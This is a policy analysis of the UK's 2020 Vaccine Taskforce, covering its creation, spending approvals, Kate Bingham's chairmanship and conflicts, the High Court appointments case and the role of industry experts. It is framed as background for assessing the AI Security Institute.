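# The UK Vaccine Taskforce of 2020 and what the AI Security Institute took from it

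## What the Vaccine Taskforce was and what it achieved

The Vaccine Taskforce was a temporary unit of the British government that chose and bought Covid-19 vaccines for the United Kingdom between April 2020 and September 2022. It sat in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), and Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it from May to December 2020. The Taskforce placed orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and the UK started vaccinating in December 2020.

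In 2023 ministers said they had modelled a new taskforce for artificial intelligence (AI) on the Vaccine Taskforce. The new body is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems. Judging whether the same design suits AI requires knowing what the Vaccine Taskforce was, what it achieved and how far its design explains the result.

### The problem in early 2020

When Covid-19 reached the UK in January 2020, no vaccine existed against any coronavirus that infects humans. A new vaccine normally takes 10 to 20 years to develop and approve, according to *Module 4 Chair's Statement* (April 2026) by Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19. The fastest earlier vaccines, against mumps and Ebola, had taken four or five years. BEIS was aiming for 12 to 18 months. In June 2020 it estimated the chance that a successful vaccine would be developed, delivered on time and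 used in the UK at between 26% and 77%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), written while the government was still buying vaccines.

Even a vaccine that worked might not reach British patients. Few companies could make vaccines at scale, every country would want doses at once, and the UK had little vaccine manufacturing of its own. Several countries also had laws that let them block exports until they had met their own needs, so a contract with a foreign factory offered only partial protection.

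### From proposal to closure

The idea came from Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had worked in the pharmaceutical industry. On 24 March 2020 he messaged Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, asking him to support a taskforce "to really get things moving", and Cummings agreed. The next day the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, decided that BEIS would lead the work instead of the overstretched Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2025) gave this account to the Inquiry; Jones was the BEIS director who had to set the unit up. Her programme board dates from 1 April, and the business secretary announced the Taskforce on 17 April.

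Civil servants ran this first version of the Taskforce, and a separate board of outside experts advised them. Jones recalled that her team made good progress but needed more senior leadership and more in-house expertise. Bingham, who sat on the advisory board, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she and Vallance had come to the same view. On 5 May the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked her on the prime minister's behalf to chair a revised Taskforce led by people from industry. She accepted in principle a day later and was formally appointed on 16 May. Nick Elliott joined from the Ministry of Defence as director general. In June he also became the senior responsible owner, the official personally answerable for the programme's delivery.

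Bingham left in December 2020 after a six-month term. Clive Dix, her deputy, served as interim chair until June 2021, and Richard Sykes, a former chief executive of the drug company GlaxoWellcome, chaired the unit in its last phase. From August 2021 BEIS shared the Taskforce with DHSC. It closed in September 2022, and permanent bodies took over its work.

The prime minister's appointment letter to Bingham contained two objectives and a request for help with a long-term vaccine strategy. Officials turned these into three formal objectives:

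1. to secure promising vaccines for the UK population as quickly as possible;
2. to provide for the distribution of vaccines to other countries;
3. to build up the UK's own capacity to develop, make and supply vaccines, for this pandemic and later ones.

By 2022 the Taskforce's first objective no longer mentioned speed and referred to "lasting immunity", because its job had become supplying boosters. The objectives never included administering vaccines. DHSC and the National Health Service (NHS) ran the vaccination programme in England, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran their own.

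### How the UK government normally spends money

Much of what people admire in the Taskforce was an exception to the ordinary rules on public spending, and those exceptions are hard to understand without knowing the rules. *Module 4 Corporate Witness Statement of His Majesty's Treasury* (Little, 2025) explains the rules to the Inquiry. Little joined the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, as director general for public spending in 2020.

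The Treasury sets each department's budget in a periodic Spending Review, with one amount for day-to-day costs and another for investment. Parliament then approves the money one year at a time. Spending more than Parliament approved, or spending on purposes it did not approve, is a breach. Parliament must approve any overspend in a further vote.

Inside the department one person answers to Parliament for the money. This is the accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary, who is the department's most senior civil servant. The accounting officer has to be satisfied on four points:

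- regularity: the spending is lawful and Parliament has authorised it;
- propriety: it meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects;
- value for money: it is worth what it costs the taxpayer;
- feasibility: the department can actually carry it out.

Just before the pandemic, BEIS would have needed several approvals, one after another, to sign a £200 million contract. Officials would first have written a business case, which argues for the spending and sets out its costs, benefits and risks. The department's investment committee would have taken about four weeks to consider it, and a BEIS minister would have had to sign it off. The case would then have gone to Treasury ministers, because BEIS could commit only £70 million without asking the Treasury. Cabinet Office ministers, who controlled commercial spending above £10 million, would also have had to consent. Whatever the amount,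 Treasury ministers had to agree to any indemnity (a promise by the buyer to cover damages a court may award against the seller) and to anything "novel, contentious or repercussive" (likely to set a precedent or create costs elsewhere).

A department facing a cost it could not foresee, absorb or avoid can ask for money from the Treasury's Reserve, after first looking for savings of its own. If it needs the cash before Parliament has approved it, the Treasury can lend from the Contingencies Fund. In June 2020, BEIS had no parliamentary authority to spend on Covid-19 vaccines, so it borrowed £5.67 million from the Contingencies Fund to buy glass vials and stoppers, which were running short worldwide.

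These rules were poorly suited to buying vaccines in 2020. Payments to manufacturers depended on trial results and regulators' decisions, so nobody could say in which financial year they would fall due. Value for money is hard to show for a product that may never exist. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, normally bought vaccines only after the regulator had approved them. A seller negotiating with a dozen governments also had little reason to wait for three sets of ministers. For the Taskforce, the Treasury kept the business cases and the four tests but raised the BEIS limit to £150 million, and a single panel of ministers from four departments approved the big deals.

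At first the Treasury funded the unit one request at a time. On 3 July 2020 the Taskforce submitted a business case for the whole programme, and on 31 July a Treasury minister approved £5.23 billion over three financial years. Negotiation over the conditions continued, which is probably why the National Audit Office dated the approval to September. BEIS estimated the benefits at between £11 billion and £231 billion. That range was too wide to be much use as a forecast, but even its lower end was about twice the cost. The Treasury increased the budget to £6.1 billion in November 2020 and eventually to £9.35 billion, as the government began to plan for boosters and new variants.

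### What the Taskforce delivered

By 8 December 2020 the Taskforce had signed contracts for five vaccines and had non-binding agreements for two more. Together these covered 357 million doses at an expected cost of £3.7 billion. The seven vaccines came from Oxford-AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna, Janssen, Novavax, Sanofi-GSK and Valneva. The British regulator eventually approved all seven, but the first three made up nearly all the doses given in the UK.

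The regulator approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the NHS gave the first dose six days later. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) describes that dose in one place as the first approved dose outside a trial anywhere in the world, and in another as the first in the western world. The narrower claim is safer, since Russia and China had already begun giving people their own vaccines before large trials had finished.

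The same review compares the dates on which governments signed deals for the three main vaccines. The UK does well in this comparison, but several of its dates are for preliminary deals, so the table adds the dates of the binding British contracts.

| Vaccine | UK, first deal | UK, binding contract | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | 17 May 2020 | 28 August 2020 | 14 August 2020 | 20 May 2020 |
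| Pfizer-BioNTech | 20 July 2020 | October 2020 | 11 November 2020 | 22 July 2020 |
| Moderna | 16 November 2020 | November 2020 | 25 November 2020 | 11 August 2020 |

The UK reached its first deal with AstraZeneca three months before the EU did, and its first deal with Pfizer nearly four months before. For binding contracts, it was only about a month ahead on Pfizer and had no lead on AstraZeneca. A preliminary deal was still useful because it could hold a place in the queue. Bingham rang the chancellor on 14 July to warn that the US was trying to buy Pfizer's entire initial supply, and the Treasury approved the British deal within 36 hours. The UK was two or three days ahead of the US on two vaccines and three months behind it on Moderna. The review gives two dates for the Moderna deal, 16 and 30 November. The earlier date matches Treasury records, which show that the Taskforce asked ministers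 to approve binding terms that day.

The AstraZeneca deal also needs care because officials and ministers had worked out its terms with Oxford University and the company before Bingham took over. The chancellor had agreed to the terms on 13 May, and the deal was dated 17 May, the day after her appointment became formal.

The gap with the EU reflects the UK's choice to negotiate separately as well as its speed. In June 2020 the European Commission invited the UK to join a scheme to negotiate with manufacturers on behalf of all participating countries. Treasury officials recommended joining because a large group of buyers might get some of the first doses. Their minister, Steve Barclay, doubted that the benefits justified handing over control, and the business secretary also opposed joining. The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) wrote in its end-of-year report that the UK declined because it would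 have had no say in decisions such as which vaccines to buy or on what key terms, and could not have kept negotiating with individual suppliers at the same time.

Estimates of the lives saved vary with the period and place they cover. The UK government estimated that vaccines had prevented 123,100 deaths in England up to 17 September 2021. (The review misprints the year as 2020, when nobody outside a trial had yet had a dose.) Hallett cited a study that estimated almost 450,000 deaths prevented among people aged 25 or older in England, and over 25,000 in Scotland, up to March 2023. Both estimates are relative to a scenario with no vaccines. Without the Taskforce, the UK would still have bought vaccines, perhaps later or in smaller amounts, so the Taskforce itself prevented some fraction of these deaths, which is much harder to estimate.

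Results on the other two objectives were less striking. The UK offered 100 million surplus doses to other countries and had delivered 84.4 million by June 2022. The government blamed the shortfall on weak demand by that stage. The UK's offer came to 1.5 doses per head of its population, compared with 2.7 for the US and 1.2 for the EU. The UK also gave £548 million in aid to COVAX, an international scheme to supply vaccines to poorer countries. To build domestic capacity, the Taskforce spent over £405 million on manufacturing, including on plants that turned out not to be needed for this pandemic.

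### The argument for copying it

People who hold the Taskforce up as a model usually have in mind some mix of five traits. Its chair came from outside government. Many of its staff came from industry, some of them as secondees, lent by their employers for a fixed time. It took a portfolio approach, backing several candidates at once because any one of them was likely to fail. Its chair reported directly to the prime minister. And it was temporary. This combination can be called outsider-led crash procurement, meaning urgent state buying led by someone recruited from outside government, under rules changed to speed it up.

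The case for building an AI body on the same plan needs four premises:

1. The Taskforce succeeded.
2. These traits caused the success.
3. AI safety work is similar enough to buying vaccines for the same traits to help.
4. The AI body really had the traits.

All four premises have to hold. If the AI body lacked the traits, for example, we could learn nothing about the model from its record. The first premise is fairly well supported, at least for the aim of getting vaccines to the UK quickly. The government's assessment of itself would not be enough to establish that, but Hallett, after a long public inquiry, also counted the vaccines among the "success stories of the pandemic" and praised the Taskforce by name.

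The second premise is much harder to establish. There was only one Vaccine Taskforce, it had all five traits at once, and it worked in a year when the science went well and it had good luck. The nearest thing to a second trial was the Antivirals Taskforce, which the government set up in spring 2021 because, as Jones explained, the model had done so well with vaccines. It worked with industry experts to find and buy pills for people who had already caught Covid-19, and the UK eventually had 4.98 million courses or doses on order. Then the Omicron variant proved milder than officials had feared, and far fewer patients needed the drugs. According to Little, DHSC recorded an initial loss of £1.035 billion on them and expected further losses. The drugs were a form of insurance, so the loss does not prove that buying them was foolish. The same caution applies to judging the vaccine purchases by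 their success.

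## A venture capitalist as chair

Kate Bingham was an outsider to the state, in that she had never worked in government and did not depend on it for a career. She was also an expert in developing drugs, so she could judge the science or the business. For most of the vaccines the UK chose, she was an insider of the industry selling them, meaning she had worked with, invested in or traded with companies that wanted the government's money. A retired retail executive with no knowledge of medicine would also be an outsider to the state, but not an expert in the field or an insider of the selling industry.

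*First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2024) describes a career spent in business. She took a first-class degree in biochemistry at Oxford, worked as a management consultant and finished a Harvard MBA in 1991. She then joined the investment group Schroder Ventures. Its biotech arm became SV Health Investors (SV), which builds and invests in biotech companies. She is a managing partner there.

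Bingham invested in therapeutics, meaning drugs for people already ill, and not in preventive vaccines. She knew how to judge an unproven medical product and the people developing it. For vaccines she relied on a team of specialists under her deputy, Clive Dix. Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had approached her on 6 May 2020 to offer his help. They had known each other for over 15 years, and she had backed him to lead two biotech companies.

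She also had a history with the makers of four of the seven vaccines the UK chose. SV had sold companies to AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, the parent of Janssen. It had also created two neuroscience companies from research GSK was giving up, with the support of Patrick Vallance, then a senior research executive at GSK. Bingham used such contacts. Her first call to BioNTech, in May 2020, was to Sean Marett, a senior executive she had backed at an earlier company.

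### Her conditions

The health secretary's offer of the chair surprised Kate Bingham. She consulted her family and several experts, including Vallance, and accepted on six conditions. She later gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry her reason for each.

| Condition | Her reason |
|---|---|
| A direct line to the prime minister | She saw tension between BEIS and DHSC, and expected ministers and officials to interfere unless she had his authority. |
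| A home in BEIS | The job was commercial. It meant dealing with manufacturers, not running vaccinations. |
| Quick decisions | She had never worked with government, but the one thing she knew about it was that it was slow. |
| A dedicated budget | She expected every request for money to go round several departments, and round again after the Treasury refused. |
| A six-month term | SV had just raised a new fund, and its investors could suspend the fund if she was not part of it. |
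| Approval of all communications in advance | She feared leaks. |

The cabinet secretary's letter of appointment largely reflected these terms. Bingham agreed to only six months, which she and the prime minister later extended by one, because of her obligations to her investors and not because of a view about how long an emergency unit should last. The reason matters because people who admire the Taskforce often admire its temporary character.

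The condition on communications worked worst. Bingham had asked to approve what the government put out, but instead she needed separate agreement from the press teams at BEIS and Number 10, the prime minister's office, for each of her own interviews and articles. That agreement often came too late. The Cabinet Office also blocked advertising for a national register of trial volunteers, although the Taskforce's approved business case had included the cost.

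### An investor's habits

Bingham wanted the Taskforce to work more like a life-science venture fund, which accepts more risk than a government department and decides much faster. At her first meeting of the advisory board, on 3 April 2020, she asked the experts how likely any one vaccine was to succeed. They put the chance at 15% for a vaccine in clinical trials and at 10% or lower for one that was not. She was used to such odds because most new drugs also fail.

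The first habit Bingham brought was due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money. BEIS officials had already hired a management consultancy to survey the possible vaccines and recommend some. Bingham thought the firm had no specialist knowledge of vaccines and moved the work to Dix's team. The team asked whether each candidate was likely to be safe, whether it would work in the people most at risk and win approval, and whether its makers could produce it quickly and in bulk.

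When Bingham arrived, some people expected the UK to back the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine and one from Imperial College London, and to order Moderna's. Dix's team doubted that Imperial's vaccine would work well enough or that anyone could make it at scale. The Taskforce tried to find it an industrial partner, failed, and left it out of the UK's portfolio.

Moderna had told ministers that the UK could be the first country outside the US to receive its vaccine if it committed to the whole cost straight away. But the company was reluctant to answer detailed questions about manufacturing, and Dix became convinced that the UK would get no meaningful supply before the middle of 2021. The Taskforce turned down a contract worth several hundred million dollars and ordered 7 million doses, enough for 3.5 million people. Bingham says that Dix was right about the timing. But the decision also had a downside,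 because Moderna stopped discussing trials in the UK and its vaccine became one of the three that the country mainly used.

Due diligence could also go wrong. Sanofi and GSK were the two largest vaccine companies in the world, and the Taskforce counted on their vaccine as a safe choice in case the newer technologies failed. In December 2020 the companies announced that they had to redesign it, and the British regulator did not approve it until two years later.

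The second habit was to shape each deal around what the seller needed. The UK wanted to protect about 30 million people at first, which made it a much smaller customer than the US or the EU, so it had to offer something besides money. Pfizer wanted little from the government, but smaller companies wanted early cash and help with factories and trials. For Novavax, a small American company, the Taskforce found space in a factory in north-east England and supported a UK trial with 15,000 volunteers. For Valneva, a French company, the government agreed to pay to upgrade its plant in Scotland. In return, the UK would get vaccine at cost plus a margin, an option on cheaper doses later and a royalty on vaccines sold abroad.

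The third was to pay in stages. A typical contract provided some money up front for manufacturing and trials, more if the vaccine proved effective, and the rest when the doses arrived. The upfront payments in the five contracts signed by 8 December 2020 came to £914 million. If a vaccine failed, the UK would lose the upfront payment but would not owe the full price.

Bingham also expected failures and wanted the public to expect them. In July 2020, when the Taskforce was preparing to announce its first deals, the BEIS press office wanted to lead with the total number of doses. She objected that many, perhaps all, of the vaccines would fail, and that as the total fell, people would conclude that the whole programme was in trouble.

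It is hard to say how much of this depended on having an investor in the chair. Since January, Vallance had wanted the government to consider every type of vaccine. The AstraZeneca deal, whose terms predated her appointment, also committed the UK to costs it could not recover if the vaccine failed. Her contribution is clearest in the choice of vaccines. She insisted that people with industry experience make the recommendations, and she was willing to drop a British candidate. When the prime minister told her he hoped the first successful vaccine would have a British flag on it, she replied that her task was to find one that worked, wherever it came from.

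### What she could not decide

Bingham could not spend public money. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she and her steering group only made recommendations. Civil servants negotiated the contracts and wrote about 30 business cases, often more than 100 pages long. Once the BEIS accounting officer had approved a case, it went to the ministerial panel. Bingham attended to answer questions, and the ministers decided. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, answered to Parliament for the result.

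Jones, speaking from the official side, also said the Taskforce was never independent of government. In venture capital terms, Bingham ran the team that finds and prepares deals, and ministers were the investment committee. She had no complaint about this arrangement and called the panel of ministers "fantastic". She did object to the standard business case, which had sections on strategy, economics, commercial terms, finance and management but none on science.

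Bingham could not make the government buy what she recommended. AstraZeneca's Evusheld was an antibody injection for people whose immune systems cannot respond properly to a vaccine. In June 2020 the Taskforce provisionally agreed to buy a million doses, enough for about 500,000 people. That December the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, wrote that he could not recommend a large purchase because circumstances had changed, and suggested about 50,000 doses if ministers still wanted some. The government made no advance purchase. Bingham considers this a serious mistake and thinks cost played a part. Counsel to the Inquiry pointed out that Whitty's letter did not mention cost.

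### Her firm and the sellers

Bingham, a biotech investor, was advising the government on which biotech companies to pay, so there was an obvious concern that she or her firm might profit. Some officials evidently shared this concern. Bingham, who received no salary, said people asked her "time and time again" what she was personally going to get out of the job.

Before her appointment became final, a DHSC official examined her activities in companies and SV funds, and the Cabinet Office signed off the result. Bingham also completed a declaration for BEIS and updated it while she was in post. According to Bingham, the outcome was as follows:

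- She left the board of Alchemab, a biotech company, and an Oxford University advisory board on spin-out companies. She did this partly to free up time.
- No fund that SV managed could invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she chaired the Taskforce.
- International Biotechnology Trust, a stock-market fund that SV managed, stopped buying and selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after she left.

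The last restriction cost the trust's investors money. People judged the trust against an index of biotech shares, and vaccine companies were a significant part of that index in 2020 and 2021. When those companies' shares rose sharply, the trust could not buy enough of them to keep pace with the index. Bingham did not put a figure on the loss.

These rules dealt with profits from vaccine shares but did not remove SV's other links with the sellers. Pfizer, GSK and Johnson & Johnson had all invested in the Dementia Discovery Fund, which SV manages, and SV often invested alongside the venture arms of Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson. SV therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with these companies. Nothing in the evidence suggests that this affected a purchase, and ministers had the final say on every large one. The government could not have removed the links without giving up much of what it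 had recruited her for.

### Her appointment and the press

The government did not advertise the post. Bingham understood officials had considered a broad list of names, and she believed the final choice was largely that of the prime minister, Boris Johnson. She knew him from university, and her mother's first cousin is married to his sister, though she says she and Johnson were not very close.

The main defence of Bingham's appointment is urgency. In a ruling on pandemic appointments, the High Court (2022) described how the government chose Dido Harding to run Covid-19 testing that same week, by a process the judges called similar to Bingham's. On 4 May 2020 the prime minister and the cabinet secretary agreed that they needed someone. Recruitment consultants supplied a main list of 21 names the next morning, officials cut it to six by the afternoon, and the prime minister made his choice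 on 6 May. Bingham accepted her post the same day.

She had also come to the government's attention through officials: Alexandra Jones had put her on the list for the advisory board, and Vallance had approved it. That counts against the idea that she owed everything to political friends, but the people involved still came from a small circle. Vallance had known her since 2006 and had sat on the scientific advisory board of the Dementia Discovery Fund. There was no competition for the job, so nobody can say who else might have done it as well.

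Bingham's husband, the Conservative MP Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister from 2019 to 2021. He did not sit on the panel that approved the Taskforce's large deals, where Steve Barclay represented the Treasury. She also had trouble getting money from the Treasury, and complained to officials there in July 2020 that the Taskforce had received none, even for its daily running costs. She described checks on her companies and funds, but did not say whether anyone had considered her marriage.

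In November 2020 British newspapers reported that the Taskforce had spent £670,000 on public relations consultants, and that Bingham had shown sensitive official information to investors at an online conference. The government replied that her presentation had focused on public information.

Bingham answered the story about the consultants in detail. The Taskforce needed hundreds of thousands of people to join its register of trial volunteers, and the BEIS press office told her it could not provide specialist support. A former head of the NHS clinical research network recommended Admiral Associates, a firm already working for the state's health research institute. Bingham spoke to its chief executive and referred her to Nick Elliott, the Taskforce's director general, whose team arranged the contract. Bingham said she had no earlier connection with the firm and no control over the budget.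 By mid-2021, more than 500,000 people had joined the register. Her account answers the charge of favouritism well, but it does not show whether the consultants were worth their price.

Bingham called the wider accusations of corruption, incompetence and cronyism false, and said that much of the material came from private briefings by Number 10 and DHSC. If so, reporting to the prime minister did not protect her from people in his office. She had already felt she needed protection in June 2020, when she asked Richard Sykes to review the Taskforce's strategy and team. He reported in July that the team was of "extremely high quality". The industry respected his opinion, but Bingham had chosen him herself, and the Taskforce had not yet signed a final contract for any vaccine.

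### The High Court ruling

In November 2020 two organisations took the government to court over pandemic appointments. They were the Good Law Project, which campaigns through legal cases, and the Runnymede Trust, a race equality think tank. They argued that the government had a practice of filling important posts without open competition or pay, and with people who had personal or political connections. This, they said, indirectly discriminated on grounds of race and disability. They cited four appointments from 2020:

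- Harding as head of NHS Test and Trace, in May;
- Bingham as chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, also in May;
- Harding as interim chair of the National Institute for Health Protection, in August;
- Mike Coupe as director of testing at NHS Test and Trace, in September.

On 4 October 2021, two months before the hearing, the claimants withdrew all parts of their case that relied on Bingham's appointment. In its February 2022 judgment, the High Court did not rule on whether her appointment was lawful. It mentioned her only for comparison, saying that urgent need was enough to explain why the government had not advertised the three posts it filled in May 2020, including hers.

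The judges rejected the discrimination claim and found that the alleged practice did not exist. The Runnymede Trust won on a narrower point, the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever they carry out their functions. The judges found no evidence that anyone had done this when deciding how to fill the posts that went to Harding in August and Coupe in September. Their formal declaration covers those two decisions and names the health secretary, not the prime minister. Civil Service World's *High Court declares Dido Harding appointment unlawful* reported that Bingham had originally been part of the case.

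The Good Law Project reads the judgment more broadly, as showing that the prime minister's process for appointing Harding in May was unlawful too. The judges did say that the government had offered no evidence of complying with the duty for that appointment either, but the complaint failed because the claimants had brought it too late. The judges thought Bingham's selection had been similar, which raises the question of whether officials considered the duty when they chose her. The court never examined that question, because the claimants had already dropped her from the case.

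## Industry experts inside a government team

In April 2020 the Taskforce was a small group of BEIS officials who consulted a board of outside experts once a fortnight. By December it had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, and the National Audit Office counted 80 of them as recruits from outside the civil service. Anyone copying the Taskforce has to choose between these arrangements, since taking advice from industry is much easier than having people from industry do the work.

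### Why advice was not enough

Alexandra Jones's programme board of senior officials reported to the business and health secretaries, the chief medical officer and Vallance. Vallance chaired the external advisory board. He and Jones chose its members from government, companies and universities after consulting the BioIndustry Association (BIA), the trade association for British biotech companies, among others.

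The advice seems to have been good. According to Jones, the board foresaw many of the difficulties of developing and delivering a vaccine. It also saw the promise of messenger RNA (mRNA), the new technology behind the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. But the officials who had to act on this advice knew little about the drug industry and, Bingham noted, had no close relationships with vaccine companies.

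On 25 April 2020 Bingham, then a member of the advisory board, emailed Vallance to say that universities with promising vaccines were negotiating their own contracts without specialists in "chemistry, manufacturing and controls", the work of turning a laboratory product into one that a factory can make reliably. She suggested a central body called Vaccines UK, owned and funded by the government, to handle all contracts and delivery. Someone like Ian McCubbin, a manufacturing expert on the board, would lead it.

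Vallance agreed that the Taskforce needed more power to help universities find partners. Some universities were talking to foreign companies that planned to make the vaccine abroad, where a government could block its export. Ministers did not create Vaccines UK, but Jones said this exchange prompted the redesign of the Taskforce, which put a chair, civil servants and outside experts in one team. Bingham was offered the chair ten days after sending the email.

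### The rebuilt team

Bingham recruited the industry experts. Nick Elliott, the director general, recruited the officials who would deal with the rest of Whitehall and make sure that the Taskforce followed the law and the spending rules. Together they formed a steering group of eleven, which met for two hours on three mornings a week. Besides Bingham, its members were:

| Member | Job in the Taskforce | Background |
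|---|---|---|
| Clive Dix | Deputy chair, choice of vaccines | Drug company executive |
| Ian McCubbin | Manufacturing | Drug manufacturing executive |
| Steve Bates | Industry links and future resilience | Chief executive of the BIA |
| Divya Chadha Manek | Clinical trials | The state's health research institute |
| Nick Elliott | Director general | Military, Network Rail, Ministry of Defence |
| Ruth Todd | Delivery and security | Factory management, Ministry of Defence |
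| Madelaine McTernan | Contracts and negotiation | UK Government Investments |
| Tim Colley | Relations with other countries | Former diplomat |
| Dan Osgood | BEIS staff and business cases | Senior BEIS official |
| Jonathan Van-Tam | Link with DHSC | Deputy chief medical officer |

Only three of these ten came directly from the life sciences industry. Chadha Manek worked with drug companies constantly, but on behalf of the state. Elliott, Todd and McTernan were officials, but Elliott had worked for Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs the railway tracks, Todd had run factories, and McTernan had worked in both the private and public sectors. People from industry chose the vaccines and planned their manufacture, while officials negotiated the contracts and ran the programme.

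McTernan came from UK Government Investments, a Treasury-owned body that specialises in complicated transactions and lent several of its staff to the Taskforce. Once Dix's team had outlined a deal with a company, McTernan negotiated the legal terms, with help from the law firm Clifford Chance. She succeeded Elliott as director general in December 2020.

Todd's contribution also required little knowledge of vaccines. In November 2020 she insisted on rehearsing the delivery of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, using pizza boxes the same size as Pfizer's containers, to find any gaps in the supply chain before the real doses arrived.

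Within weeks, Dix assembled a small team of vaccine specialists below the steering group. One of them, Giovanni Della Cioppa, had run clinical development for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GSK. Dix recalled in *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD* (2025) that his recruits started work on the day he approached them, sometimes weeks before they had a contract.

After the June 2020 reorganisation, Public Health England, which helped to run the country's other vaccination programmes, complained that the Taskforce's senior boards did not always include people with experience of deploying vaccines. NHS England said the Taskforce had consulted it regularly. But neither organisation had regular senior representation until September, even though the choice of vaccine determined how cold the NHS would have to keep it and how many people it had to vaccinate before an open pack expired.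 The Taskforce also depended on Public Health England to help it get the licence it needed to buy vaccines legally.

### Secondment and consultancy

The National Audit Office did not break down the 80 outsiders any further, so nobody can tell from its figures how many were secondees, contractors or consultants. The distinction matters because a government can get outside expertise in at least four ways:

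- advice: experts give their opinion, usually part-time, and someone else decides what to do with it;
- secondment: an employer lends a person, who works under the host's direction and later goes back;
- hiring: a person works directly for the government, permanently or for a fixed term;
- consultancy: a firm agrees to do a piece of work, decides which of its staff will do it and hands over the result.

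Contractors, who sell their own time without becoming employees, fall somewhere between hiring and consultancy.

A secondment can look like consultancy on paper, as Dix's did. The UK government's *Clive Dix appointed Deputy Chair of the UK's Vaccine Taskforce* described him as chief executive of C4X Discovery, a drug discovery company. C4X lent him to the Taskforce and invoiced it for three days a week, although he says he worked full-time. Consultancies also charge for their experts' time, but Dix worked for Bingham, recruited his own team and stayed to help turn its recommendations into deals.

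The Taskforce also found some of its staff through the government's lists of approved consultancies. It offered consultants with health experience a secondment or a short placement, which let them work as members of the team.

When Bingham took the survey of the world's vaccines away from BEIS's consultants, she told Elliott that the government could not outsource it to people who lacked the relevant expertise and relationships. Given time, an outside firm could perhaps have read the same trial data. But without a ten-year relationship with a senior executive, it would have found it much harder to call and ask whether the factory would be ready.

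In June 2020, Dix's team advised the government to stop funding Imperial College London's vaccine. Todd's office then asked Newton Consulting to check the team's work. According to Dix, the consultants knew too little about life sciences and took another six months to reach the same conclusion.

Dix was not neutral, since the consultants were checking his judgement. Officials also had some reason to want a second opinion before taking the advice of people from industry to give up on a British vaccine. But six months was far too long. By the time the consultants agreed with Dix, the UK was about to start vaccinating people or had already started.

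The Taskforce still bought a lot of outside help while Bingham was in charge. It expected to spend £91 million on running costs up to 2022–23, about 1.5% of its £6.1 billion budget. Of this, it set aside £13 million a year for legal and professional services, which over three financial years would come to £39 million, more than two-fifths of the running costs. The Taskforce also paid the data company Airfinity for access to its database of vaccines in development, and it hired the communications consultants whom the press later criticised.

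Bingham wanted specialists who belonged to the team to decide which vaccine was likely to work. Lawyers drafted contracts and Airfinity supplied data, but neither made that decision. These purchases were therefore consistent with her objection to consultants, though they would contradict a general rule against using them.

Her successors were less strict about using consultants. In June 2021 the Taskforce's directorate for British manufacturing commissioned the management consultancy McKinsey to report on the vaccine industry in the UK and worldwide. A year earlier, she had taken a similar survey away from consultants. Relying on a consultancy carried less risk by 2021, because the emergency had eased and the report was meant to inform a longer-term manufacturing programme.

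### The BioIndustry Association and manufacturing

Manufacturing is the clearest example of what industry experts added, partly because their work on it began before the Taskforce existed. On 10 February 2020 Steve Bates of the BIA offered Vallance the help of its members. The BIA then surveyed the UK's capacity to make vaccines, and by 3 March the results had confirmed that the country had no capacity to make mRNA vaccines. Vallance and research funders had already identified this as a UK weakness in January.

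Bates told The Medicine Maker that in February the association's network was also helping Oxford and Imperial plan manufacturing. University scientists can design a vaccine and make enough for a small trial, but making millions of doses requires different equipment and skills. The survey was also useful because experts who knew what British factories could do were able to challenge claims about how soon production would start.

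In March the BIA set up its own vaccine manufacturing taskforce under McCubbin, who had been vice-president of global supply at GSK. On 21 March Bates asked Vallance to connect such a group with central government. Three days later Vallance proposed the Vaccine Taskforce to Dominic Cummings. By mid-April the head of the civil service had received a briefing with a slide headed "We do not have sufficient vaccine manufacturing capacity", which counsel showed to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025).

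McCubbin and Bates then joined the Taskforce, which had money to spend on the problems they had found. One of these was "fill and finish", the last stage of production, when a factory puts the vaccine into sterile containers. The BIA reviewed four options:

1. use existing plants for human medicines;
2. convert plants that filled containers with animal medicines;
3. put the vaccine in small plastic containers instead of glass vials;
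4. build new plants.

It recommended multi-dose glass vials from existing plants and identified the Wockhardt factory in Wrexham as the best choice. In August 2020 the Taskforce reserved a production line there for 18 months, before anyone knew which vaccine would need it. The National Audit Office put the cost at £42 million. AstraZeneca's vaccine eventually used the line.

The Taskforce's experts also helped build a network of manufacturers for the AstraZeneca vaccine. Oxford Biomedica, which received government-funded equipment, became the main source of doses given in the UK. In late 2020 the Taskforce sent manufacturing specialists to the Halix plant in mainland Europe to help it produce more vaccine from each batch.

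Good technical advice did not guarantee a useful investment, because the experts could judge whether a factory was suitable but could not know which vaccines would succeed. In April 2020 the owner of a factory built to make animal vaccines in Braintree, Essex, offered the site to the government. BIA experts helped the Taskforce assess it, and BEIS approved £127 million to buy and convert it. The Taskforce later assigned the plant to a vaccine from the German company CureVac, but that vaccine then had disappointing trial results, and Braintree never made a Covid-19 vaccine.

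It is also unclear how much of the success in manufacturing came from having the experts inside government. The BIA was still an outside body when it did its survey and started helping Oxford. Joining the Taskforce gave the BIA's people access to a budget and a direct part in decisions, which probably mattered most for investments like the one in Wrexham. Bates himself gave much of the credit to the network of companies and universities that the UK had built before 2020. Without it, the Taskforce would have had far fewer people to recruit.

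### Conflicts of interest

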